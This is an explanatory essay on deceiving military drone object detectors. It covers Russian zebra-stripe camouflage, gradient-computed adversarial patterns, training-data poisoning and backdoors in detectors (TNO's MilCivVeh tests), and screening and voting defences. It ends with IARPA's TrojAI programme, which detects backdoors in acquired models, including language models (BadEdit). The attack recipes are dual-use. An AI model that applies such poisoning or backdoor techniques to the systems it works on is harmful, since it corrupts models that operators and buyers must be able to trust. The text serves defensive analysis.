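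No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said they would not save the trucks "in any way", according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He has an obvious reason to say so, and a human pilot can hit a striped truck even if software fails to recognise it. The doubts of Military Informant, a Russian military channel, are more credible because they go against its own side. According to Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), the channel thinks the stripes are unlikely to affect current algorithms but adds that only practice will tell.

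The striped paint also makes trucks far easier for a person to spot, and Newdick points out that developers could teach a drone to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Conversely, CSIS reports that software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. Because people and models make different mistakes, a disguise is less likely to fool both, but a drone without a link to an operator has to rely on the model alone.

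Russia began covering parked bombers with old tyres in about August 2023. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise the aircraft from above. Her account makes the trick plausible, but she gave no figure for how often it had worked.

Decoys are meant to cause the opposite error, a high score where there is no target. Russia has painted outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases to draw missiles onto empty concrete. A decoy has to resemble the training images, whereas camouflage has to make a real target look different from them. A model that recognises aircraft across a wide range of appearances may therefore detect an aircraft covered with tyres but still mistake a painted outline for a target.

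### Computing a pattern that lowers the score

An attacker with a copy of the detector can calculate a disguise for an evasion attack instead of guessing. The attacker starts with a random pattern, pastes it onto pictures of vehicles and runs the detector. Because the attacker has the model's weights, a computer can work out how a small change in each of the pattern's colours would raise or lower the score the detector gives the vehicle. The computer changes all the colours slightly to lower the score, then repeats the process many times.

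A pattern tuned to one photograph tends to fail as soon as the camera moves. Attackers therefore lower the average score over many simulated views, a method called expectation over transformation, which *AdvScene* (2026) describes as common practice. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the pattern *P* that makes this total as small as possible:

average over *x* and *t* of *S*(*x*, *P*, *t*) + *a* × *U*(*P*) + *b* × *R*(*P*)

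Here *x* is a picture of a vehicle and *t* is a random change of viewing angle, distance and lighting. *S* is the highest score the detector gives the patterned vehicle under those conditions. *U* is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce, and *R* is a penalty for sharp jumps between neighbouring colours, which a distant camera would blur. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much the penalties count. The attack succeeds in any frame where *S* falls below the detector's threshold, but a low average doesn't guarantee success in every frame.

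### A printed pattern on three cars

Many physical tests of vehicle camouflage use scale models. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) printed its patterns on 1:24 models of an Audi, and *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected images onto 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long. These tests use a real camera but don't reproduce the distance, vibration and weather that a real drone would face.

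Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report results from full-size cars. They fine-tuned the detector, YOLOv3, an older but widely used design, on overhead pictures of cars and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of it. One printed pattern covered much of the car's roof, and another lay in strips on the ground around three sides of the car. Cameras captured 7,351 frames of a grey, a white and a blue car in sun and shade, from about 40 metres up beside a street and from a drone about 60 metres above a car park. The paper cites an earlier publication for its outdoor results, so the filming may predate 2026.

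| Place of the pattern | Fall in score, pasted in digitally | Fall in score outdoors, from 40 m | Fall in score outdoors, from a drone at 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 73% | 66–80% | 79% in shade; 49% and 25% in sun |
| On the ground around the car | 86% | 57% and 25%, both in sun | – |

The ground strips were the most effective attack in digital tests but did worse than the roof pattern outdoors. Woo and Lee think the roof pattern did better there because it stayed visible. Their abstract gives only the good results from the street, although the drone footage is closer to military use. If a car normally scores 0.9, a 79 percent fall leaves 0.19, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the detector misses the car. A 25 percent fall leaves about 0.67, and the detector still reports it. The digital and outdoor columns use slightly different measures. Nobody can film the identical frame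 outdoors with and without the pattern, so the researchers compared average scores.

Random patterns also worked surprisingly well. In the digital test, the detector's average precision, a summary of precision and recall, was 56 percent on bare cars, 20 percent with a random roof pattern and 6 percent with the optimised one. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised pattern. The detector's scores support them, falling by 73 percent with the optimised pattern and 29 percent with the random one. Measured by average precision, however, the random pattern did more than two-thirds as much damage as the optimised one. Simulated changes of weather and light, with no pattern at all, lowered average precision from 56 to 34 percent. An army without a copy of the enemy's model might therefore get much of the benefit from a randomly patterned tarpaulin, which makes the Russian stripes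 seem more reasonable.

Other patterns have lost more of their effect when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), a detector's average confidence in five objects, including a car and a stop sign, rose from 0.55 when the pattern was pasted in digitally to 0.88 when it was printed.

### Distance, angle and movement

At long range a camera can't record a fine pattern. If the drone's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a metre on the ground fills about 28 pixels from 60 metres away, but only about three from 500 metres, where the Lupynis starts to steer itself. At that distance a pattern one metre wide is a smudge, while an 8-metre truck still covers about 27 pixels. Broad stripes over the whole truck therefore stay visible from farther away than a detailed print on its roof.

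The view also changes during the approach. To a drone descending at 20 degrees, the truck's flat roof appears about a third of its actual length, and the sides fill more of the picture. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed printed patterns that hide people from detectors. Average precision in detecting people rose from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew to 9 metres, and it was lowest when the pattern faced the camera to within about 30 degrees. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *VFACamou* that patterns optimised as flat images do not cope with the changing angles and light of drone reconnaissance.

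Movement blurs the remaining detail in a pattern. A truck at 54 kilometres per hour moves 15 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second, which smears any detail smaller than that along the direction of travel. In Woo and Lee's street test, the roof pattern worked a little less well on moving cars than on parked ones, but it still cut their scores by about two-thirds or more.

These limits apply less to a pattern that covers the whole target. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports clothing that hid its wearer from a person detector in more than 90 percent of attempts at most angles around the body, while ordinary camouflage clothing had almost no effect. The result shows that viewing angle is not a reliable defence, although clothing on a pedestrian is easier to film up close than a truck is from a drone.

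### A second sensor, and decoys built to deceive it

A thermal camera records heat instead of colour. White and green paint give off heat in much the same way, so stripes that confuse an ordinary camera may barely show in a thermal picture, while the engine's heat remains visible. Newdick expects the Russian paint to have less effect on infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the paint's effectiveness depends on how a drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras, and on whether the paint is used with thermal camouflage.

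How the software combines the two cameras matters as much as having both. If it accepts a target when either camera detects one, a truck must hide from both, but a decoy needs to fool only one. If both cameras must agree, a decoy needs the right shape and the right heat, but a truck can escape by hiding from one. Developers can choose the rule according to which error is worse. Requiring agreement is safer for a weapon flying over roads that civilians also use, but it makes the Russian paint more useful.

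Armies already build decoys to fool more than one kind of sensor. TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* describes a US Army exercise in Germany in which soldiers placed transmitters beside inflatable decoys. The transmitters sent out the kind of signal the opposing side's electronic warfare teams were looking for. An analyst who checked a picture against a radio intercept would have found that they matched.

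Deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations, according to Trevithick (2026) in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*. A drone could move a false signal from place to place, which would make it more convincing than one from a fixed transmitter. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* proposes reviving "ghost armies", units dedicated to deception, because cheap drones and constant surveillance make ground forces so easy to find. Neither the Army's plans nor the CSIS proposal provides evidence of how well such deception works against a trained detector.

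### Training on disguises, comparing frames and holding fire

The most direct defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate deceptive patterns, add correctly labelled pictures of them to the training set and retrain the model. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) offers patterns for this purpose that use a limited palette, as real military camouflage does. Armed forces can use them to attack their own detectors before an enemy does.

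Training of this kind helps most against patterns like those in the training set. Zheng and colleagues retrained several defences on a large collection of patterns, then tested them on a clothing design outside that collection. With one defence, which finds and blanks out suspicious patches, average precision for detecting people rose from 4 percent before retraining to 71 percent after it. With another, it rose only from 18 to 22 percent. Attackers who knew how a defence worked could also design patterns that defeated many of the defences tested. PAD, one that held up well, took about 30 seconds per image, longer than the 18 seconds a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes to cover its last 500 metres.

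A bigger or newer model isn't a defence by itself. In *REDPHYS*, Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026) attacked 13 models that answer questions about pictures and found that neither size nor extra training in physical reasoning made them robust. The attacks most like painting a truck, which changed only physically plausible parts of the scene, had little effect. The models answered 33 percent of questions wrongly on average, the same as with unaltered pictures. The more damaging attacks altered the whole image or added text, which an enemy can't easily do with paint. The attackers had no access to the models' weights, so an enemy who got them from a captured drone might do better.

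Comparing frames is a cheaper defence. If a pattern hid a truck in 60 percent of frames and each frame were an independent trial, the chance of missing it in ten consecutive frames would be 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 percent. Real frames are not independent, because the same stripes seen from nearly the same angle cause the same mistake, so frames from different parts of the approach are more useful. Once the software has found the truck, it can follow it without recognising it again in every frame. Requiring several frames to agree before an attack filters out brief false alarms, but it also gives a disguised truck more chances to avoid detection.

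A model can also abstain when its score is neither high nor low. If the link works, the drone sends the picture to a person, who will usually see a truck in strange paint. If the link is down, the drone flies on and the truck survives, but abstaining also avoids a possible strike on the wrong vehicle. Lowering the threshold would catch more striped trucks but also select more wrong targets. De Cubber gives the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalise to school buses.

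### A missed retraining cycle

Humphreys expects any single paint scheme to stop working once developers have retrained the model on thousands of images of it, after which the other side can change the paint and start again. The swirling pattern that followed the first zebra stripes may be an early case of such a change. Painting a truck is quick, but the developers have to notice the problem, collect and label pictures, retrain the model, test it and deliver the new weights. Noticing can be slow because the software gives no alert when it misses a truck. Somebody has to find the truck by watching the footage, and a drone without a link may never send any.

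Suppose Russia paints its trucks in a new pattern that works, and Ukrainian engineers need 14 days to get a corrected model to the front. A connected unit is vulnerable for those 14 days. A unit that is out of contact on the delivery day has to wait two more weeks for the next update, so it is vulnerable for 28 days. If Russia changes the pattern again on day 21, the connected unit will have had an effective model for one week. The isolated unit will receive its first correction a week after the change, and that update may not cover the new pattern.

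Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026), in *Software-Defined Defence*, describe a wider form of this problem, in which armed forces buy equipment over decades but the AI models inside it need updates within days or hours. Updating models that quickly would shorten the time a disguise keeps working, but it would also leave less time to inspect the thousands of new pictures in each update, many taken on roads where the enemy decides what the camera films.

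## A poisoned detector of military vehicles: the TNO experiment

An enemy who can alter the pictures or labels in an update could teach the detector a mistake in advance. In September 2025 Liezenga and colleagues at TNO tested how well this works on military vehicles. They assumed that an enemy secretly pastes the same small square patch into some of the pictures used to train a detector, and relabels every object in those pictures as a military truck. Later the enemy attaches a printed copy of the patch to a tank or a building, and the detector should report trucks wherever the patch is in view.

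This attack requires access to the labels as well as the pictures. Parking patched tanks where an enemy drone will film them isn't enough, because the people who label the footage would still label the tanks correctly. The more likely attacker is someone who handles the data after filming, such as a labelling contractor or the publisher of a free dataset.

Military pictures are scarce, so the TNO team built its own collection, MilCivVeh, from public online sources. It has 1,456 pictures with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. The vehicles are fairly large in the frame and most of the pictures were taken from the ground, so the collection only loosely resembles drone footage.

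### The attack on two detectors

*BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced four attacks, using patches that make a false object appear, relabel the object they touch, relabel everything in the picture or make an object disappear. TNO used the one that relabels everything. In *BadDet*, with 30 percent of the training pictures poisoned, this attack succeeded against the detector YOLOv3 in 48.5 percent of cases on COCO and 75.7 percent on VOC2007, two collections of everyday photographs.

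Liezenga and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained versions of YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10 on MilCivVeh. They tried nine patch sizes at each poisoning rate, and the ranges below cover all nine. F1 is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 77.4–86.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 62.0–75.1 |
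| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9–92.2 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9–86.1 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 64.6–76.7 |

No setting produced an attack that both worked well and stayed hidden. The most successful attack worked 52.2 percent of the time, but it lowered YOLOv3's F1 score from 94.2 to 71.5. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, YOLOv10's F1 score fell by only three to seven points, which a developer might overlook, but the attack failed at least nine times in ten.

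A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the defender puts the detector into service. If precision and recall are equal, a detector with an F1 score of 94.2 misses about 6 vehicles in 100, and one with a score of 71.5 misses about 28. A developer who saw so many misses would look for the cause and soon find it in the training pictures. With 40 percent of them altered, a developer who opened five at random would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one with a patch.

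The loss is visible only on a test set with correct labels. Developers often split one collection of pictures into training and test sets. If the adversary altered the collection before the split, the test set contains the same patches and false labels, so errors caused by the patches are scored as correct. A small test set from a separate source, with labels the developer has checked, avoids this.

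### Did the patch cause the errors?

The false labels may explain why, in many cases, the detectors misread unpatched pictures as frequently as patched ones. At a poisoning rate of 30 percent, a detector that does not use the patch is trained on similar tanks labelled "tank" in seven pictures out of ten and "truck" in the other three, so its classifications of tanks in general become less certain. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the mislabelled data harmed the detectors more than the patch did, and they found no clear relation between the size of the patch and how well it worked.

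The success rate can also overstate an attack because a detector may draw two boxes around one object, one with the wrong label and one with the right label. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, retested the BadDet patch that makes a detector mislabel the object it touches. On COCO the patch succeeded more than 99 percent of the time with three different detectors, but the detectors also reported the correct class for 45 to 76 percent of the objects. An analyst who sees both "tank" and "truck" on the same vehicle has to work out which is correct, but can still see that it may be a tank.

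The gap between the TNO results and the original ones is hard to interpret because Liezenga and colleagues used a different patch, made it partly transparent and fine-tuned on a much smaller collection of pictures. The size of the collection can't be the whole explanation, since the original attack did better on VOC2007, which has about 10,000 pictures, than on the far larger COCO. All the TNO patches were digital, so the study doesn't show whether a printed patch on a real tank would activate the backdoor.

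### How AutoDetect looks for a patch

The same team built a tool, AutoDetect, that screens pictures before anyone trains a model on them. Its core is an autoencoder, a model that compresses a picture into a shorter code and rebuilds the picture from it. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary COCO photographs, so it rebuilds familiar textures well and a strange patch badly.

AutoDetect compares the rebuilt picture with the original and records the error at every pixel. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels covers only 0.6 percent of a picture of 320 by 320, so averaging the error over the whole picture would hide it. AutoDetect instead slides a window of 25 by 25 pixels across the picture, one pixel at a time, and averages the error within each position, or slice. The picture's score is its worst slice:

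score = the largest, over all slices, of the average error within the slice

The tool then compares the score with slice errors from pictures known to be clean, 99 of them for MilCivVeh. AutoDetect fits a bell curve to these errors and flags a new picture if its score lies far enough into the upper tail. Liezenga and colleagues suggest a cut-off at the 95th percentile or higher. Developers have to measure the false-alarm rate on their own data, because the tool compares the worst slice of the new picture with all the slices of the clean ones, so a 95th-percentile cut-off won't necessarily flag 5 percent of clean pictures.

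The study compares methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which avoids having to choose a cut-off. The curve plots the share of poisoned pictures caught against the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect method has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

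| Method | MilCivVeh | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.941 | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| PAD | 0.902 | 0.633 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.538 | 0.637 | 0.555 |
| TRACE | – | 0.924 | 0.939 |

PAD, the slow defence that worked well against printed patterns, comes close to AutoDetect only on the military pictures. PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where every picture shows nearly the same product, and three other inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO. The TRACE figures come from its own developers. TRACE examines a trained detector's behaviour, so it can't screen a dataset before training.

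AutoDetect is poor at detecting small patches. With its usual slices, its AUROC on COCO falls to 0.527 for a patch of 15 by 15 pixels and 0.503 for one of 10 by 10, because a small patch fills only part of a slice and averaging over the slice dilutes its error. Smaller slices raise the AUROC to 0.831 for the 15-pixel patch but only to 0.632 for the 10-pixel patch. At a poisoning rate of 30 percent, YOLOv10's highest attack success rate came with the 10-pixel patch and YOLOv3's with the 15-pixel patch, which gives little support to Liezenga and colleagues' suggestion that such small patches may be too weak to matter.

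The patch's appearance affects how easily it is detected, too. AutoDetect found a chessboard most easily, probably because such stark contrast is rare in photographs, and had more trouble with a picture of a banana on a white border. The study did not include the last practical step of removing the flagged pictures, retraining the detector and checking that the backdoor was gone.

### Five hundred false alarms

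Each AUROC test used every picture twice, once clean and once patched, so half of the pictures were poisoned. A real collection would probably contain far fewer. Suppose a screening tool catches 90 percent of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. If an adversary poisoned 100 pictures in a collection of 10,000, the tool would flag 90 poisoned pictures and 495 clean ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms would be correct. If the adversary poisoned 3,000, the tool would flag 2,700 poisoned pictures and 350 clean ones, and about 89 percent of its alarms would be correct. The alarms are therefore more reliable when poisoning is heavy, but a developer would probably notice heavy poisoning without the tool.

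The tool is still useful in the harder case. A reviewer checks 585 pictures instead of 10,000, though the tool misses 10 poisoned ones. Deleting all 585 without looking would be quicker, but it would also remove the clean pictures that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. These may well include trucks in striped paint, which developers need to retrain a detector against new camouflage.

Human review works for a visible patch but much less well for subtler changes. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 attacks. They missed more than 86 percent of the correctly labelled poisoned pictures whose pixels had changed only slightly. The same research found that five defences relying on a clean reference set failed when less than 1 percent of that set was poisoned. AutoDetect was not one of the five, and it may be less sensitive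 to such poisoning because it pools millions of slices. But a developer who takes 99 unchecked pictures from a collection that is 1 percent poisoned has a 63 percent chance of including at least one poisoned picture.

SAGE uses a small set of verified pictures, some clean and some poisoned, to find other poisoned pictures. It compares each unchecked picture with this set and gives more weight to the verified pictures that the unchecked one most resembles. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned pictures in attacks that use no trigger, and discarded less than 2 percent of the data. It has been tried only on classifiers, which give a whole picture one label. It also requires somebody to find a few poisoned examples first, which a review of AutoDetect's alarms might supply.

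Other defences act during training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes methods that pick out the pictures a model learns unusually quickly, which are often the poisoned ones, and make the model unlearn them.

### A guarantee by majority vote

None of these methods is guaranteed to find every poisoned picture. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defence for classifiers that tolerates a limited number of them. The defence divides the training pictures into separate groups by a fixed rule based only on each picture and its label. It trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every new picture.

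Suppose that 50 models vote 36 to 14 that a picture shows a tank and not a truck. A poisoned example that the adversary adds goes into one group and can affect only one model. At worst, this model switches from "tank" to "truck", which narrows the gap by two votes. After ten poisoned examples the vote is 26 to 24, and "tank" still wins. An eleventh could produce a tie. In general:

number of examples tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2, rounded down

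If ties go to the runner-up, the gap counts as one vote smaller, which gives ten in this example. The guarantee holds whatever the poisoned pictures look like. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data.

The figure of ten applies to examples that an adversary adds or removes. Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one group and the new version may enter another. The TNO attacker alters existing pictures, so the same vote would tolerate only five altered pictures.

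Accuracy falls because each model trains on so little data. With 50 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi got 70 percent of test pictures right, while a single good model trained on the whole collection exceeds 90 percent. For half of the test pictures, the answer was correct and guaranteed not to change if an attacker added or removed up to nine training examples, out of 50,000. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example in several models, but it still covers only a limited number of poisoned examples. Poisoning 30 percent of MilCivVeh would mean altering more than 400 pictures, and 50 models can never tolerate more than 25 changes. Each model would also have only about 29 pictures to learn from.

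Voting takes a lot of processing time and storage on a drone. If one model needs 20 milliseconds per frame, 50 models running in turn on the same processor need one second, in which a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers 28 metres. They also need about 50 times the storage of a single model. A detector, unlike a classifier, reports several boxes per picture, so the system would have to work out which boxes show the same vehicle before it could count the votes.

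Detector Cleanse, Chan and colleagues' proposed defence against their own attack, would also burden a small processor. It blends parts of other objects into each detected object, about 100 times per box, and checks whether the detector's confidence changes as it should. AutoDetect adds no computing load to the drone because it runs at the base before training. It also uses fewer computing resources than its rivals. One of the inspection methods needed more than 100 gigabytes of memory on COCO and VOC2007, and PAD would not have finished the full datasets within a week.

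### Attacks that alter fewer pictures

Liezenga and colleagues call poisoning attacks on detectors underdeveloped, but warn that the stealthier methods already used against classifiers could change this. Cheng, Hu and Cheng had made one such attempt earlier, in *Attacking by Aligning* (2023), by training detectors to treat a patch as background, so that they miss an object carrying it. They left every label correct and reported more than 92 percent success on COCO with 5 percent of the pictures poisoned. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack with patches scaled to the size of the object, it succeeded only 32 to 38 percent of the time. Varying the patch size during training raised this to between 55 and 80 percent.

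The strongest evidence that a detector needs little poisoning comes from *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025). The trigger is an arrangement of ordinary objects, a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers changed labels in 1,779 of COCO's 118,287 training pictures (1.5 percent) and left the images unaltered. The detectors' accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 0.9 percentage points. In videos the researchers filmed, the detectors mislabelled or missed the person under the umbrella more than 95 percent of the time on average. The attack stayed effective at poisoning rates above about 0.9 percent.

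AutoDetect would find nothing in these pictures, because they contain no patch. The attack's weak point is its labels. A reviewer who checked 100 random pictures would have a 78 percent chance of seeing at least one that the attacker had changed. The reviewer might not suspect an attack, though, because ordinary collections also contain labelling mistakes, and a missing box looks like carelessness. If a second, independent team also labelled a sample, reviewers would have a better chance of noticing that the mistakes cluster around one kind of scene. The attack also needs a scene that is already common in the collection. The filming took place within 17 metres of a fixed camera, so the results provide little evidence about how the attack would work with a drone's view.

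Other recent attacks need more poisoned data than TNO used, or more control over training. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) use a mug as the trigger, poison 30 to 70 percent of the pictures and give the attacker control of the whole training process. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoning data alone is unreliable against detectors, because raising the poisoning rate often failed to make the attacks work or ruined accuracy on clean pictures. Their own stronger attack poisons half the pictures and also changes the training procedure. They did not test the umbrella attack, the main evidence against their conclusion. A small, fixed number of poisoned documents may be enough to attack a language model, whatever share of the training data they make up.

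An attacker controls training whenever a developer downloads weights that the attacker made. Chan and colleagues simulated this by training YOLOv3 on poisoned COCO pictures and then fine-tuning it on clean pictures from VOC2007. After fine-tuning, the success rate of the patch that relabels everything, the kind TNO tested, dropped to 14.5 percent, but the patch that makes a false person appear still worked 92.1 percent of the time. A developer who inherits such a detector could screen every picture in their own collection and find nothing wrong, because the poisoned pictures never left the attacker's computer, so they would have to look for the backdoor in the weights.

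## Backdoors in acquired models: the TrojAI programme

In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to look for backdoors in finished models. It was designed for the case where a buyer receives a model's weights but cannot see the data used to train it. Work began in 2020, and in 2022 IARPA added more kinds of AI and the task of removing backdoors. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that buyers can reduce the risk by scanning, but that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean. It describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

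IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but which an adversary has trained to classify anyone with a military patch as a civilian. The patch would have to be rare in the buyer's test pictures, or the buyer would notice the errors.

An attacker has several ways to reach a model before the buyer does. Anyone can download a popular model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found flaws that gave them access to private files on SAP's AI platform and to private models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Insiders are also a risk. An intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of one of its models. The attacker may not need to train anything, because a method called BadEdit plants a backdoor in a language model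 by editing its weights directly, using 15 example texts and altered copies of them.

Reese and colleagues know of no hidden trigger in use outside research, and scans of public repositories with TrojAI's tools found no coordinated attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because a backdoor that the tools cannot detect would have produced the same result.

### 19,264 models with known answers

To measure how well a detector works, testers need models they know to be clean or backdoored. A team led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained 19,264 such models, about half with backdoors, and divided them into 27 sets. The smallest model had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters.

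In each round, NIST published some labelled models for practice and kept the test models on its own computers. The competing teams, from companies and universities, submitted detectors as self-contained programs, which NIST ran without a network connection. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outside teams could also enter. Most rounds had a further set of hidden models, to show whether a team had tuned its detector to the test through repeated submissions. NIST also made practice models scarcer over time, as they would be for a real buyer. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 practice models, and a language-model round in October 2024 had 11.

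The early rounds covered image classifiers. Later ones added text, object detectors, malware and network-traffic filters, language models, and agents that learn by trial and reward. One simulated agent drove like a small car towards a green target and avoided a red obstacle. When other objects flanked or tailed it in a set formation, it drove at the obstacle instead. An enemy in the field could activate this kind of trigger by manoeuvring near the vehicle, without touching its sensors.

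NIST at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so teams spent much of their time making their detectors' predictions less confident. It later switched to AUROC. TNO also used AUROC to evaluate AutoDetect, but on images rather than whole models.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Weight analysis means searching the model's parameters for unusual patterns without running the model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) describes a simple version that uses only the last layer of an image classifier. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, which in most designs are never negative. The last layer has one row of weights for each class and, leaving out a small constant, calculates:

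score of class *c* = sum over all features *i* of (weight of *i* in row *c* × value of *i*)

If the trigger turns every picture into a "truck", the truck row has to give a high score to features that come from tanks, cars and everything else. Training therefore raises many weights in that row, and their total stands out. Suppose the totals for four classes are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3 and 2.4, and the total for "truck" is 4.9. Dixon's Q test, a standard check for a single outlier, divides the gap between the suspect and its nearest neighbour by the full range:

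Q = (4.9 − 2.4) ÷ (4.9 − 2.0) = 0.86

A common cut-off for five values is 0.71, so the test flags "truck". A backdoor that affects only tanks requires less change to the row and would probably be harder to find this way.

Most TrojAI teams calculated statistics for every layer of a model, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and trained a second, much simpler model on these to separate clean models from backdoored ones. One team fed the 1,000 most informative weights directly into a logistic regression.

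Comparing weights position by position works only if each position has the same role in every model. Models fine-tuned from one base usually keep their neurons in the same order, but models trained from random starting weights do not, so the team sorted those models' weights by size within each block before comparing them. This raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of handwritten digits. On one group of fine-tuned models, sorting discarded useful information and lowered AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

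A buyer of a fine-tuned model should therefore get a trusted copy of the base model and subtract its weights from the fine-tuned model's. Reese and colleagues found that a common base made detection significantly easier, and *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) examines the same comparison. But if the backdoor was already in the base, as when someone fine-tunes a poisoned detector on clean pictures, subtraction removes much of the evidence.

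### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the error. The developer chooses a class, and a computer searches for the smallest change that makes the model give this answer for every picture. In simplified form, it looks for the patch *P* that makes this total as small as possible:

average over pictures *x* of *L*(*x* with *P*, *t*) + *a* × size of *P*

Here *t* is the chosen class, *L* is a penalty that grows as the model becomes less confident that the picture shows *t*, and *a* sets how heavily to penalise a large patch. The computer adjusts the patch step by step, much as an attacker computes a printed camouflage pattern, then repeats the search for the other classes.

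A large enough patch can make the model give any picture any label, so the developer compares the smallest patch that works for each label. Suppose the smallest patches that make the model label every picture "tank", "car", "bus" or "ambulance" cover between 900 and 1,200 pixels, while 40 pixels are enough for "truck". The model has probably learned a shortcut to "truck", and the developer can confirm this by putting the 40-pixel patch on new pictures.

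The search takes much longer if the backdoor affects only one class. With 20 classes there are 380 ordered pairs to try, and an object detector multiplies these by the many candidate boxes in each picture. Older scanners needed about 50 hours per object detector, but the time limit in TrojAI was 10 minutes. ODSCAN, from a team at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, runs every search for a few steps and continues only with the promising boxes, which cuts the time to a few hundred seconds.

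Words are harder to search than pixels because a computer can't change a word slightly. Another program from the same team, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary and adjusts those probabilities instead. It reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on text models.

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. It also relies on the model reacting to triggers that are close to the real one, because those reactions guide the search. Researchers at Indiana University, who also took part in TrojAI, designed an attack that removes much of this guidance and showed that it could defeat such searches.

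### Results by round

The table shows the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues list for each family in selected rounds. A dash means they give no figure for that family.

| Models tested | Date | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Text sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
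| Traffic-sign classifiers | September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, more varied | February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware filters | November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic filters | February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models | April 2024 | – | 1.00 |

The two object-detector rounds are the most relevant to the reconnaissance drone. In August 2022 all the models used one dataset and two architectures, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. In February 2023 the datasets and architectures varied more. The best weight analysis fell to 0.75 and the logistic regression did little better than guessing, while ODSCAN still reached 0.93. Weight analysis also tends to get worse as models grow, because a backdoor can spread over more weights and change each of them less.

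Many detectors were overfitted to the models of a particular round. When NIST tested image detectors from three rounds on the models from all three, one team's entry did well on the round it was built for and poorly on the other two. Another team's entries worked on a wider range of models with each round. Combining the best entries of several teams beat the best single entry in ten of the first eleven rounds.

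Even the detectors that scored well would raise many false alarms, as with screening pictures, because backdoors are surely much rarer in any real marketplace than in TrojAI's test sets.

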